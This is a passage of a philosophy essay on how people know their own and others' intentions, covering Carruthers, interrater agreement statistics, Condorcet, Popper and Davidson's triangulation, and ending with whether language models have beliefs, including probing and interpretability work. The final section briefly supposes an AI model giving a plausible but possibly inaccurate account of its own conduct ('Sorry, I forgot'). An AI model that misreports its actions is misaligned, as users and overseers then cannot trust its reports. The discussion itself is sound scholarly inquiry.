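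Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who draws heavily on experimental psychology, thinks that Ann has to interpret herself even while she is acting. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people have a single mental faculty for working out what anyone thinks, and that it receives only sensory information. When Ann applies it to Ben, its evidence is his words, his behaviour and the situation. When she applies it to herself, its evidence also includes her feelings, mental images and inner speech, but it has no direct access to her decisions or beliefs. Because the interpretation is quick and unconscious, it seems to her that she knows her own thoughts directly.

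Carruthers remains a realist about attitudes, so he thinks Ann's interpretation of herself can be wrong. He even denies that silently saying "I'll leave his name off" is a decision. The words lead her to act only if she also wants to do what she has told herself she will do. She could say them without intending anything, or intend to leave Ben out without putting it into words.

Carruthers's evidence includes patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. In one case, experimenters showed the word "walk" only to the half that could not speak. The patient got up, and when they asked him why, he said he was going to get a Coke. The half that spoke had no access to the real cause, but the answer came as readily as a true one would have. Carruthers argues that if people knew their own attitudes directly, they should be able to tell when they were doing so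 and when they were guessing, and apparently they can't.

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich defend the opposite view, that the mind has a separate mechanism for detecting its own current beliefs and desires. They can accept most of this evidence, because they agree that people have to work out the *causes* of their behaviour much as an observer would. Evidence that we sometimes interpret ourselves does not show that we always do. Choice blindness also gives Carruthers less support if many participants knew what they had chosen. But even if Carruthers is right, Ann usually has much more evidence than Ben, who can't hear what she says to herself. She would then interpret herself with better information than he has, but also with a motive to reach a flattering conclusion.

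### When Ben could be right and Ann wrong

Ann may sincerely say she forgot even though she noticed Ben's name was missing as she clicked "send" and then lost the memory, as in Byrne's example of the rabbit. No theory of self-knowledge gives her special authority over a moment she can't remember. If Ben finds a message she sent a friend a minute later, saying it was too late to put his name back, he knows something about her state of mind at the time that she no longer does.

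Ann's judgment of her own motives is less reliable. In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire compared how well people, their friends and strangers judged the same people's personalities, checking their judgments against laboratory behaviour and test scores rather than self-reports. People judged their own anxiety better than their friends did, but friends were better judges of traits such as intelligence and creativity, where vanity can distort people's views of themselves. All three groups were about equally good at judging easily seen traits, such as talkativeness. Wanting credit at a colleague's expense is both hard to see from outside and unpleasant to admit, so Vazire's results do not clearly favour Ann or her friends. The results also concern lasting traits, so they cannot settle what Ann wanted on one particular Friday.

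We could better test the third colleague's theory by looking for a pattern across Ann's reports, as Nisbett and Wilson did across shoppers' choices of stockings. Suppose she has written 40 reports with other people, and left out a co-author's name in six of the ten that went to the directors but in only one of the other 30. Each omission seemed to Ann like a separate slip, but together they would be good evidence that a wish for credit affected what she forgot, provided that the reports for the directors were not also the most rushed. This would not show that she *intended* to leave anyone out, since position affected which stockings the shoppers chose even though none of them intended to choose the pair on the right.

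For that, Ben would need signs of the kind of planning that Bratman describes. For example, he might compare two versions of the file and find that the template had restored his name and Ann had deleted it again. If she still said that she forgot, most people would conclude that she was lying, though she might conceivably be sincere. Ben would have trouble telling which, given how badly people detect lies, but he would not need to know, because in both cases he would be right about what she intended and her account would be false.

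None of these studies measures how often people are sincerely mistaken about whether they intended something as simple as leaving off a name. Without that evidence, Ben should give Ann's word more weight on what she intended than on why she forgot, and discount both because she has an interest in being believed. He should be equally careful if she gives in and says she must have meant it. Some people in the choice experiments readily explained choices they had never made, and Ann might similarly explain an intention she never had after a week of hearing from her colleagues what she did and why.

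## What agreement between observers shows

Ben can point out that he isn't alone. Two colleagues also think Ann meant to slight him. Someone who appeals to agreement in this way could be claiming any of three things:

1. Agreement is evidence. If several people think Ann meant it, she probably did.
2. Agreement makes a judgement objective. One person's view of Ann is only an opinion, but a view that several people share is something more.
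3. Agreement makes a judgement true. If everyone thinks Ann meant it, then she did, because there is nothing else for "she meant it" to be about.

A person can accept that agreement is evidence and reject the other two claims. Two positive blood tests give a doctor better evidence of an infection than one does, but the tests don't cause the infection.

### How much agreement there is

Two people can agree often by luck. Suppose they each sort the same 100 acts into intended and unintended, with these results:

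| | Second rater: intended | Second rater: unintended |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: intended | 40 | 15 |
| First rater: unintended | 15 | 30 |

They agree on 70 acts. But each of them called 55 acts intended and 45 unintended, and two people who handed out those labels at random would agree on a proportion of about 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic, *kappa*, that allows for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

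κ = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree. Suppose two raters judge 100 acts. They both call 93 unintended and one intended, and they disagree on the other six, with each rater calling three of those intended. They agree 94% of the time, but kappa is only about 0.22. In an office where people nearly always assume the best of each other, they will agree about most acts without being much good at picking out the few that someone meant.

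Neither figure measures accuracy. If every act in the table was either intended or not, one of the raters is wrong about each of the 30 acts they dispute, so their average accuracy is at most 85%. Agreement doesn't prove that they are right about the other 70, and if they are both wrong about all of those, their average accuracy is 15%. Two raters who called every harmful act intended and every harmless one unintended would have a kappa of 1, but they would often both be wrong if people who judge the chairman in Knobe's story are biased.

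### When several judges are better than one

The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority can be more reliable than any of its members. Suppose three judges each have a 60% chance of correctly saying whether an act was intended, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. So the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With eleven such judges, it is right about 75% of the time.

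By the same arithmetic, a majority is less reliable than a single judge when each judge is usually wrong. If each has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that further. If three judges each have a 60% chance of being right but always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, no more often than one judge alone.

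Judges can make the same mistakes without having met. In their later analysis of lie detection, Bond and DePaulo found that some people look more honest than others, whether or not they are lying, and that this affected the verdict more than any other difference between individuals. If Ann has a shifty manner, ten strangers who watch her separately may all wrongly decide that she is lying. Their mistakes are independent only if, given what Ann really intended, one judge's mistake does not make another's more likely.

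Clare can calculate how much the two colleagues' support for Ben should change her opinion. After Ann restored the name, Clare put the probability that Ann wished to slight him at 0.12. If each colleague has a 60% chance of judging this correctly, whether or not Ann wished to slight him, each vote for Ben multiplies Clare's odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Two independent votes raise her probability to 0.23. The third colleague thinks Ann wanted the credit and had no wish to slight anyone, and his vote lowers it to 0.17. If one of Ben's supporters is only repeating what the other told her, Clare should count the two as one vote, which returns her probability to 0.12.

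Even this may give the colleagues too much credit. Clare has already taken the title page into account, so if they formed their opinions from the same page, those opinions add nothing to what she knows, except perhaps that she read it correctly. They can give her reason to change her mind only if they have seen something she hasn't.

People also say they agree when they don't. In 1956, Solomon Asch published an experiment in which 123 students compared the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors all give the same obviously wrong answer. About 37% of the students' answers matched the actors', although people who judged alone almost never made a mistake. Ben's colleagues, who heard his story over lunch, have much less evidence than the students had. Clare would learn more by asking each of them privately, and would have learned even more by asking before they talked to Ben.

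### Consensus and accuracy about people

Psychologists who study how people judge one another's personalities measure consensus and accuracy separately. In the *social relations model*, which David Kenny developed with colleagues, everyone in a group rates everyone else, and the researcher splits each rating into parts:

rating = group average + perceiver effect + target effect + relationship effect + error

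Suppose people in an office rate each other's spitefulness from 0 to 10, and the average is 3. Ben rates everybody one point higher than most people do. The office rates Ann one point above average. Ben also dislikes Ann in particular, which adds another two points to his rating of her. Ignoring error, he gives her a 7, but only one of the four points above average reflects what the office agrees on about Ann.

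That one point could still come from a shared prejudice. In 1988 Linda Albright, Kenny and Thomas Malloy reported three studies in which 259 people rated others in their group before they had a chance to interact. The ratings showed significant consensus on two of the five traits, extraversion and conscientiousness. Physical attractiveness seemed to explain most of the consensus about extraversion. But the ratings on both traits also correlated to some extent with how people rated themselves, so the shared impression had some value.

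Trustworthiness is closer to what Ann's colleagues are judging. People often agree about which faces look trustworthy. In *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness from Faces* (2013), Nicholas Rule and colleagues tested whether these judgments are accurate. People who saw only photographs rated corporate criminals as no less trustworthy than other executives, and military criminals as no less trustworthy than military heroes. The researchers also tempted students to cheat on a test, and how trustworthy a student's face looked was unrelated to whether the student cheated.

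In 1991 Kenny explained why consensus and accuracy do not always increase together. In his model, two people's agreement about a third person, Ann, depends on how much each has seen of her, how much of it they both saw, whether they interpret it alike, how consistently she behaves, how far they rely on irrelevant things such as her looks, and whether they have talked to each other. If they saw the same few incidents and interpret them alike, they will agree from the start. Seeing more of her may make them more accurate without increasing their agreement. They can also come to agree by talking to each other, even if neither gains any more evidence. His later model, PERSON (2004), separates what people perceive of someone's actual personality from stereotypes and from each perceiver's private opinion. Kenny used it to explain, among other things, why consensus about someone grows so little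 as people get to know them.

David Funder has been more willing to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. In 1995 he and two colleagues found that a person's friends from home and friends from college agreed to some extent about what that person was like. The two groups mostly had not met, so gossip and shared incidents can't easily explain the agreement. In the same year Funder proposed that an accurate judgement requires four things: the person does something *relevant* to the trait, it is *available* to the observer, the observer *detects* it, and the observer *uses* it correctly. He multiplied the four together. If each is 0.8, accuracy is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and if any is zero, accuracy is zero.

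On this model, Ann's colleagues cannot make up for missing evidence by agreeing with one another. She sent the report alone at her desk, so none of them saw whatever she did that would have shown her intention. They have to rely on what was left behind, such as the edit history, or on what they know about her in general.

Observers' general knowledge of a person can be very useful. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (2010), by Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones, combined 263 samples covering 44,178 people whom others had rated. Observers' ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance better than self-ratings did. Knowing someone intimately improved accuracy much more than just meeting them often, as colleagues do. But as with Vazire's results, several people who are right that Ann is ambitious can still be wrong about her intention on Friday.

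### Objectivity as testing by others

If "objective" means that no observer's opinion makes a claim true, Ben's accusation was already objective on Friday, before any of his colleagues had an opinion about it. Their later agreement did not change whether Ann had intended a slight.

Karl Popper used the word in another sense. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he held that scientific statements are objective because other people can test them, and that a scientist's conviction, however strong, does not justify anything. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he imagined a Robinson Crusoe who builds laboratories on his island and writes papers that happen to match the ones scientists publish elsewhere. Popper thought Crusoe's science would lack something, because nobody else could check his results or correct his prejudices.

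Popper's objectivity requires that others be able to test a claim, not that they agree with it. Ben's colleagues agreed with him over lunch but tested nothing. If Ben says the edit history will show that Ann deleted his name by hand, anyone who thinks he is wrong can open the file and check. If a friend of Ann's searches it for a way to clear her and finds none, that supports Ben's claim more than his two colleagues' agreement does.

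Popper used agreement to explain where testing stops. Every test relies on some further statement, such as that the history records a deletion at 4:52, which could itself be tested, and so on without end. Popper said that scientists stop at statements they all find easy to accept, and he compared their decision to a jury's verdict about what happened. But he added that a verdict isn't true just because a jury has accepted it, which is why courts can overturn one. Similarly, if everyone in the office accepts what the history shows, they can reasonably stop checking it until someone finds out that the clock was wrong.

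Popper's standard is harder to apply to one intention than to a law of nature. He wanted scientists to study effects that anyone could repeat, and nobody can repeat what happened on Friday. Ann's colleagues can test only the consequences of her intention, and there may be no lasting ones. If so, Ben's claim about her intention is still true or false, but hardly anyone can test it.

### Whether agreement could make it true

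Agreement in the office may make Ben an author, but it doesn't determine what Ann intended. If her colleagues' agreement made it true that she intended a slight, they could change what she intended last Friday by changing their minds this Tuesday.

A majority can also hold opinions that contradict each other. Suppose that Ann slighted Ben if she noticed that his name was missing and wanted it to be missing, and not otherwise. Three people might judge the matter like this:

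| | Did she notice? | Did she want it? | Did she slight him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's views are consistent. But if the majority's opinion made things true, Ann would have noticed and wanted it but would not have slighted him. Legal theorists call this the *doctrinal paradox*, because panels of judges can run into it. Requiring everyone to agree removes the contradiction, but then if even one person in the office disagreed, there would be no truth about what Ann intended.

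Donald Davidson connected truth with other people in a more interesting way. In the essays that make up Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, he argues that without communicating with others nobody could have any beliefs at all, including false ones. His main argument goes like this:

1. Anyone who has a propositional attitude has many beliefs.
2. Anyone who has beliefs has the concept of a belief.
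3. Anyone who has the concept of a belief has the concept of error, because a belief is something that can be false.
4. Only someone who has communicated with others can have the concept of error.
5. So only someone who has communicated with others can have propositional attitudes.

For the first premise, Davidson discusses Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves and goes up a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. Malcolm says that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree nearby, and Davidson finds it hard to make sense of asking whether the dog therefore believes that the cat went up the oldest tree nearby. He also doubts that the dog can believe anything about a *tree* without having many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water.

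The second premise relies on surprise. Suppose I think there is a coin in my pocket and find none. I may just be startled, but to be surprised I must realise that my belief was false, which requires the concept of a belief. Davidson thinks that having any one belief requires a general stock of beliefs, and that nobody could have such a stock without sometimes being surprised in this way.

Davidson admits that he cannot prove that the concept of error requires communication, and offers an analogy instead. If I were bolted to the ground, I could tell an object's direction but not its distance. To work out the distance, I would have to sight the object from both ends of a baseline. Davidson thinks that two people who talk about the same thing have a similar baseline, and that this gives them the idea of how the thing is, as opposed to how it seems to either of them. He calls this *triangulation*.

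Disagreement is as important here as agreement. James (2016), in *Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity*, discusses an example that Dagfinn Føllesdal put to Davidson. A linguist who suspects that "Gavagai" means "Lo, a rabbit" sees a rabbit and asks "Gavagai?", but a tree is hiding the rabbit from the speaker, who says no. A linguist who tried only to maximise agreement would count that answer against a correct translation. Davidson replied that creatures usually react together to a threat or a treat, and that the exceptions first give them a sense of error and of a world independent of them. On James's reading, the main purpose of triangulation is to explain how we come by the idea of error.

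Davidson later also used triangulation to explain what thoughts are about. He thought that what a simple thought is about depends on what normally causes it. But when a child says "cow", the causes include the cow, the light it reflects and the stimulation of the child's eyes. Nothing about the child alone settles which of these she is talking about. If her mother reacts to the same thing, and each reacts to the other's reaction, one can trace the causes of both their reactions back to the cow, where they meet.

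In "Three Varieties of Knowledge", Davidson draws these ideas together. I usually know my own thoughts without evidence, I know other people's thoughts from their behaviour, and I know about the world through my senses. He argues that none of these kinds reduces to the others and that each requires the other two, and he compares them to the legs of a tripod. On his view, Ben needs thoughts of his own and a world that he shares with Ann to interpret her, and he could not have thoughts if he had never communicated with anyone. If Davidson is right, someone who knew only his own mind, as the epistemological solipsist claims to, would have no thoughts to know.

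But the argument does not help Ben's colleagues. Davidson calls intersubjectivity the root of objectivity because it depends on interaction with the world, "not because what people agree on is necessarily true". He does think that most of our plainest beliefs must be true, since their normal causes determine what they are about, so nobody could be wrong about cows in general. But any particular belief may still be false, and a belief about what Ann was up to on Friday is much less plain than one about a cow.

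He also says that a community of minds is "the measure of all things", but this need not mean that agreement makes things true. He compares the community to the metal cylinder at Sèvres that used to define the kilogram. Nobody could check whether the cylinder weighed a kilogram, because it fixed what a kilogram was, but people could still be wrong about the weight of a sack of potatoes. Similarly, Ben and Ann may have the idea of being right about someone only because they grew up among other people, and all of those people could still be wrong about Ann.

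Asking someone else doesn't give Ben a standard outside his own judgement either. Davidson imagines asking Sebastian whether Davidson's account of Basil is fair, and points out that he must then interpret Sebastian's answer. When Ben counts the first colleague as agreeing with him, he is making another judgement about a mind. She may have said "Typical Ann" and meant that Ann is forgetful.

### Objections to triangulation

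Kirk Ludwig has raised the main objections, some of them first in a 2005 book with Ernest Lepore. In *Triangulation Triangulated* (2011), he argues that one person can supply both points of view by looking twice. Suppose I think I see a man on a hillside. Two minutes later, from closer up, I see a small withered tree in the same place. A man can't have turned into a tree, so I conclude that I was wrong before. I have then found a use for the idea of error without a second observer.

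Ludwig also denies that a second creature settles what a thought is about. If two people watching the news cry out together, their reactions have many causes in common, including the light from the screen, the signal in the cable, the studio and the reported events. In practice we take their thoughts to be about the cause that human beings would naturally notice, but then we are relying on a fact about our own psychology and assuming that the people we interpret are like us. That assumption is well supported for other humans, but it is empirical, and Davidson wanted to show what *any* thinker must be like.

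Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, defends a version in which triangulation does both tasks at once. On her account, the causes of a thought don't come already sorted into kinds, so the thinker has to help decide which count as the same. She can do this only if she can tell what *is* the same from what merely *seems* the same to her. Suppose a woman who has been alone all her life finds no blackberries on a bush where she expected some. She might decide that it is the same bush and the berries have gone, or that she took a wrong turn. Verheggen argues, much as Wittgenstein did about a private language, that whatever seems right to this woman will be right, because nobody else has a say. If two people disagree about the bush, they have to settle it in a way that neither can dictate.

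Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, replies that the consequences of a wrong decision will often show that it was wrong. He also imagines Robin, an exact physical duplicate of you who forms by chance out of sand, sea water and coconuts on a desert island. Robin seems to look for food, build a shelter and arrange rocks on the beach to spell "HELP". On another island, a second Robin meets Friday, a duplicate of your best friend, and they seem to argue about whether they have visited a certain bush before. If the solitary Robin's behaviour allows a wildly different interpretation, and so doesn't settle what she thinks, there should be a matching interpretation of Friday's behaviour. The two interpretations will fit together, so adding Friday doesn't settle what Robin thinks.

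Verheggen answers that Ludwig compares patterns of behaviour from outside, but that we can understand what gives words their meaning only from within a conversation. She says she grants the solitary woman thoughts only for the sake of argument, to show that the woman could never objectively settle a disagreement with herself, and so could not have had thoughts after all.

Ludwig seems to have the stronger argument. The woman may be the only judge of the bush, but that doesn't make her right, and she may go hungry if she is wrong. Two people can also settle their argument by agreeing on the wrong bush. If their agreement can be mistaken, the bush determines whether they are right. Another person gives the woman another way to discover a mistake, often a very good one, but it is hard to see why it should be the only way.

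### Animals and infants

If thought requires language, then chimpanzees and babies have no beliefs or intentions. This result is awkward because we successfully explain what animals do by what they believe and want. Davidson accepts that these explanations work, but he compares us to someone who doesn't know how a heat-seeking missile was built and explains its path by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. This person may be justified in saying so and would still be wrong. Davidson grants that the comparison is imperfect, because we can explain the missile's path better by mentioning what its designers wanted, but often have no better explanation of what an animal does.

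Davidson is also tempted by an example from Donald Weiss. Arthur, a kind of superdog from another planet, hatches alone on Earth and never meets anyone. One day he heats a piece of metal and finds that it won't bend when he hammers it. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and manages to bend the metal. Davidson agrees that if Arthur was surprised, he has beliefs and can reflect on them. He objects only that Weiss's description assumes what it is meant to show.

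Recent experiments with chimpanzees further challenge his view. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) gave chimpanzees conflicting evidence about where a reward was. The animals kept their first choice when the new evidence was weaker than the old and changed it when the new evidence was stronger, as a formal model of rational belief revision predicted. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees represent the evidence and weigh it in a reflective process. A talk abstract from the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology conference (ESPP 2026) describes four studies of whether chimpanzees also respond to evidence about how good their evidence is (second-order evidence) and to what they learn from others.

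An animal that gives up a choice because its reason turns out to be bad appears to have some grasp of error, even though it has no language. A follower of Davidson can say that "weighing evidence" is only our description of what the chimpanzee does, as "wanting" was of the missile. But that reply is weaker for the chimpanzee than for the missile, because nobody has a better explanation of the chimpanzee's behavior that leaves out its beliefs. Chimpanzees live in groups, though, so the experiments don't show that a creature that had always been alone could think.

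Infants raise a similar difficulty. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that fifteen-month-old babies looked longer when a person reached for a toy where it really was than when she reached where she should have wrongly thought it was. This suggests that children have some grasp of false belief before they can say much. Later attempts to replicate such findings have had mixed results. Davidson himself says that we have no good vocabulary for the stages between a newborn, who has no thoughts, and a child who can talk. It may be more accurate to say that children acquire the concept of error gradually, and that conversation greatly improves it.

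### One person against the rest

Even if Davidson's argument succeeds, it doesn't settle the office quarrel, because everyone in the office learned a language long ago. Clare still has to decide how to weigh the views of two colleagues against those of one.

Counting the people on each side is a poor way to weigh their testimony. Suppose another colleague was standing behind Ann on Friday and says that the template removed Ben's name as the file opened. If someone in that position would be right 95% of the time, her word multiplies the odds in Ann's favour by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Each person who sides with Ben and has a 60% chance of being right multiplies the odds the other way by only 1.5. Eight such people would be needed to outweigh her if their judgements were independent, and more than eight if they all relied on the same title page.

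Ann was even closer to the event, and she may be the only person who thinks she forgot. If she did forget, she is right and the rest of the office is wrong, however many of them there are. But Clare can't give Ann's word as much weight as the colleague's, because Ann would probably say the same thing if she were guilty. If an innocent Ann would certainly say she forgot, and a guilty one would say so nine times out of ten, her denial multiplies the odds in her favour by only about 1.1. That gives Clare hardly any reason to believe her, even if Ann is telling the truth and is in the best position to know it.

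## Whether language models have beliefs and intentions

Suppose Ann had asked an AI assistant to prepare the title page, and the assistant had left off Ben's name. When Ben asks why, it replies, "Sorry, I forgot." Ann gave the same excuse, but Ben has less reason to treat the assistant's reply as a report of what happened. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that repeatedly calculates which fragment of text is likely to come next and adds one. Its developers trained it on a huge amount of human writing, then trained it further to give helpful answers. People who leave out a name often write that they forgot, so a program trained on such writing would probably produce the same sentence whether or not anything inside it resembled forgetting.

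*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, contrasts language models with animals. When an animal behaves as if it is in pain, nobody supposes that it learned to do so by imitating creatures in pain. But a language model learned to write about thoughts and feelings by imitating people. The solipsist says that any behaviour could occur without the mental state that normally goes with it. With a language model, we also know that imitation could have produced the behaviour without the state.

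### Which replies to the solipsist still work

The argument from analogy loses the most force when applied to language models. Mill relied on the fact that other people have bodies like his, and Hyslop on the fact that they have brains like his. A language model has neither, and it did not learn to talk as a child does. Critics already objected that Mill generalised from one person to all the others, and applying his argument to a language model would mean generalising from one person to something that is not a person.

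Those who treat behaviour as a criterion of a mental state accept that further information can undermine it. Facts about how developers train a language model seem to be information of this kind. Gomes's defence of testimony is also weaker here, because it treats what people say as revealing their own minds, and the minds revealed by the assistant's words may be only those of the people who wrote its training text.

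Inference to the best explanation holds up better because it doesn't require other minds to resemble mine. The hypothesis that Ann has a mind had no serious competitor, but for the assistant, imitation is a rival explanation. Both could be true, because forming something like beliefs might be the best way to imitate a believer. Functionalists can also allow for machine intentions, because they define an intention by its causes and effects, which might not require a brain.

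Researchers can record what a language model computes, restart it from the same point, change one thing and watch the result. Ben has no such access to Ann, because nobody can look inside her head or replay last Friday. Lewis asked, as a question of principle, how to work out Karl's beliefs from all the physical facts about him. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) thinks the corresponding task for AI systems is closer to a practical one.

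### The case for beliefs and desires

Many users already talk to chatbots as if they had beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that this practice is a reason to attribute undemanding states such as knowledge, belief and desire to them, though other evidence could defeat that reason. It recommends more caution about consciousness. Cappelen and Dever (2025) go further in *Going Whole Hog*. Starting from observations of what ChatGPT does, they conclude that it is a complete cognitive agent.

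Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, give reasons to distrust the practice of attributing beliefs and intentions. People who watched a film of moving triangles and circles described pursuit, conflict and fear. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot, credited it with understanding because of superficial cues in its replies. Cappelen and Dever answer that this impression quickly disappears with ELIZA but survives with a modern language model. Freire and colleagues reply that a better performance could just strengthen the illusion. They seem right that the practice proves little by itself, because people developed it when everything that could hold a conversation was human and they didn't have to distinguish believers from fluent imitators.

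A common argument against attributing beliefs and intentions to language models is that they only predict text. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, borrows a reply from Dennett, who observed that a person consists of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If mindless parts ruled out agency, people would not be agents either. List proposes asking instead whether we explain a system well by treating it as an agent.

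In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal states that represent the world and dispositions to act on them. Goldstein has also worked with Harvey Lederman on a purely interpretivist account, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Lederman think a chatbot wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to achieve whatever goals its instructions add.

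### Whether one belief predicts many answers

The interpretivist's claim is about prediction, so one can test it. Suppose a language model reads a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf, and gives a 40% probability that a certain player is the werewolf. If the model believes this, it should also accept a bet that wins two points if that player is the werewolf and loses one if not, since the expected gain is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points. It should refuse the bet if its probability is below a third.

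Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models 16 questions of this sort about each of 500 games, 500 patients who might need a test for kidney disease, and 500 comparisons from social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. For each case, they assumed that a single hidden number represented how strongly the model believed the answer was yes. They estimated this number from some of the model's responses and used it to predict the others.

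For the most capable models, the predictions ranked responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They remained accurate on question types and subjects that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit their method. Using two numbers instead of one for the hidden state did not improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often decided differently when the researchers presented the same choice as a bet.

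These results count against Worden's argument in *AI and World Models* (2026) that nobody can construct a workable theory of how a large neural network behaves. He says such a theory would have to list billions of connection strengths, so we can't reliably predict from a network's success in one test how it will do in the next. But a single number is a much simpler theory, and it carried over to new tasks. Worden could fairly reply that an engineer who has to guarantee safety needs more than predictions that are usually right.

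The experiment shows less about desire and intention. Each question concerned a single yes-or-no fact, and many specified which mistakes the model should avoid or what a bet would pay. The questions did not test what a model pursues when nobody has given it a goal. Smolin and Wilder also acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the hidden number is a belief. A realist about attitudes would want to know what the number corresponds to inside the model.

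### What makes an inner state a belief

*Are language models rational?* (2024) considers a quick argument that language models have beliefs. A language model can tell you that Paris is the capital of France, so it knows this, and whatever knows something believes it. The paper objects that carrying information is not enough, since a printed atlas does that without believing anything. Even an internal state that represents the world need not be a belief, because beliefs have their own standard of correctness. If Ben's name is missing from the cover, Ann is mistaken if she believes it is there, but not if she only imagines it there.

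In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend the view that a language model, like a library, only transmits what people have written, so that even its new sentences inherit their meaning from human text. They then argue that this view has difficulty explaining how a model can apparently use a new name to refer to a new thing. No earlier text used the name in that way, and one explanation is that the model itself intends to refer to something.

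Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's words could have literal meanings only if the model had certain kinds of intention, and that it cannot plausibly have them. They conclude that its outputs are meaningless. This is hard to accept, since people constantly act on what chatbots tell them. But the conclusion's implausibility does not by itself show that models have these intentions, because one could instead deny that literal meaning requires them.

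Researchers have also looked for beliefs directly, using *probes*, small programs that learn to tell from a model's internal activity whether the sentence it is processing is true. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two early probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that they failed in very basic ways, for instance on sentences with "not" added. A probe learns whatever separates the true sentences from the false ones in its training examples, which might be whether the model believes them or how often people write such things.

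In a companion paper, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like. It should be *accurate* on subjects the model has had a chance to learn about. It should be *coherent*, so that the model does not count both a sentence and its negation as true. It should be *uniform*, working the same way across different subjects. And the model should *use* it to produce its text. A probe that merely matches the truth meets only the first condition.

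Some later work gave better evidence that a network uses the information probes find in it. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and built probes that identified, from its internal activity, which squares held black or white pieces. When they altered that activity so that the probe read a black piece as white, the network's moves suited the altered board. As Chalmers says, this makes a stronger case that the network represents the board, because the internal state affects what the network does. But Othello is a very simple setting, and the researchers always know the true state of the board.

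### Believed, wanted or only represented

Chalmers suggests studying a system's *generalised propositional attitudes* without first deciding whether it has a mind. For example, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. These states help to explain what it does, even if it has no beliefs or desires in the full sense. In later work he also speaks of "quasi-beliefs". We can likewise ask what the assistant's goals were without deciding whether they were mental states. Chalmers thinks some of the remaining dispute over what counts as belief is verbal, because people use the word for several different notions.

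He also points out that much research on the inside of AI systems finds concepts, whereas we need to know the systems' attitudes. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a second network to break down Claude 3 Sonnet's internal activity into 34 million units, only about a hundred of them active at a time. One unit responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it, Claude kept writing about the bridge.

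If researchers found units for "omit" and "Ben" active while an assistant was preparing a title page, the assistant could have been representing an instruction to omit Ben or an instruction not to. Even finding the complete proposition "Ben's name is off the cover" would not show what the assistant intended, because it could believe the proposition without intending to make it true.

| Attitude to "Ben's name is off the cover" | What one would expect the assistant to do |
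|---|---|
| Believes it | Answer "no" if someone asks whether Ben's name is there |
| Has it as a goal | Leave the name off, and take it off again if the template restores it |
| Only supposes it | Work out what would follow, without acting as if it were so |

Chalmers would like a *thought log*, a running list of a system's attitudes and their contents. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log of the assistant's work would show whether the assistant had the omission as a goal, only expected it as a side effect of using a template, or never represented it.

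Nobody can produce such a log yet. Probes need examples whose right answers researchers already know. Researchers can list true and false sentences, but they have no comparable list of a model's goals. Other researchers have edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not name the Eiffel Tower when given the words "Rome has a tower called". Someone who believed that the tower had moved would presumably do both. Chalmers reasonably compares unstable answers to Schwitzgebel's in-between beliefs, but in-between beliefs make such a log harder to write.

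The most suggestive evidence of an intention in a language model comes from an experiment, described by Beckmann and Butlin, in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with one that ended in "grab it". A unit for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. That state then guided the writing of the line and brought about the word it represented. This resembles Bratman's account of intention, on which someone who intends an end works out the means to it. However, the plan covered only one line of verse, and the experiment is not evidence that a model has long-term aims or intends to mislead anyone.

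### Role play

Murray Shanahan thinks we should treat much of what chatbots write about themselves like the lines of an actor, who isn't confessing when he says "I have killed the king". In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he describes the language model as a simulator that maintains many possible characters at once. The conversation so far might suit an apologetic assistant, a sarcastic one or a liar, and each further sentence narrows the range. On this view, a chatbot that writes "Sorry, I forgot" is producing a line that fits one of these characters.

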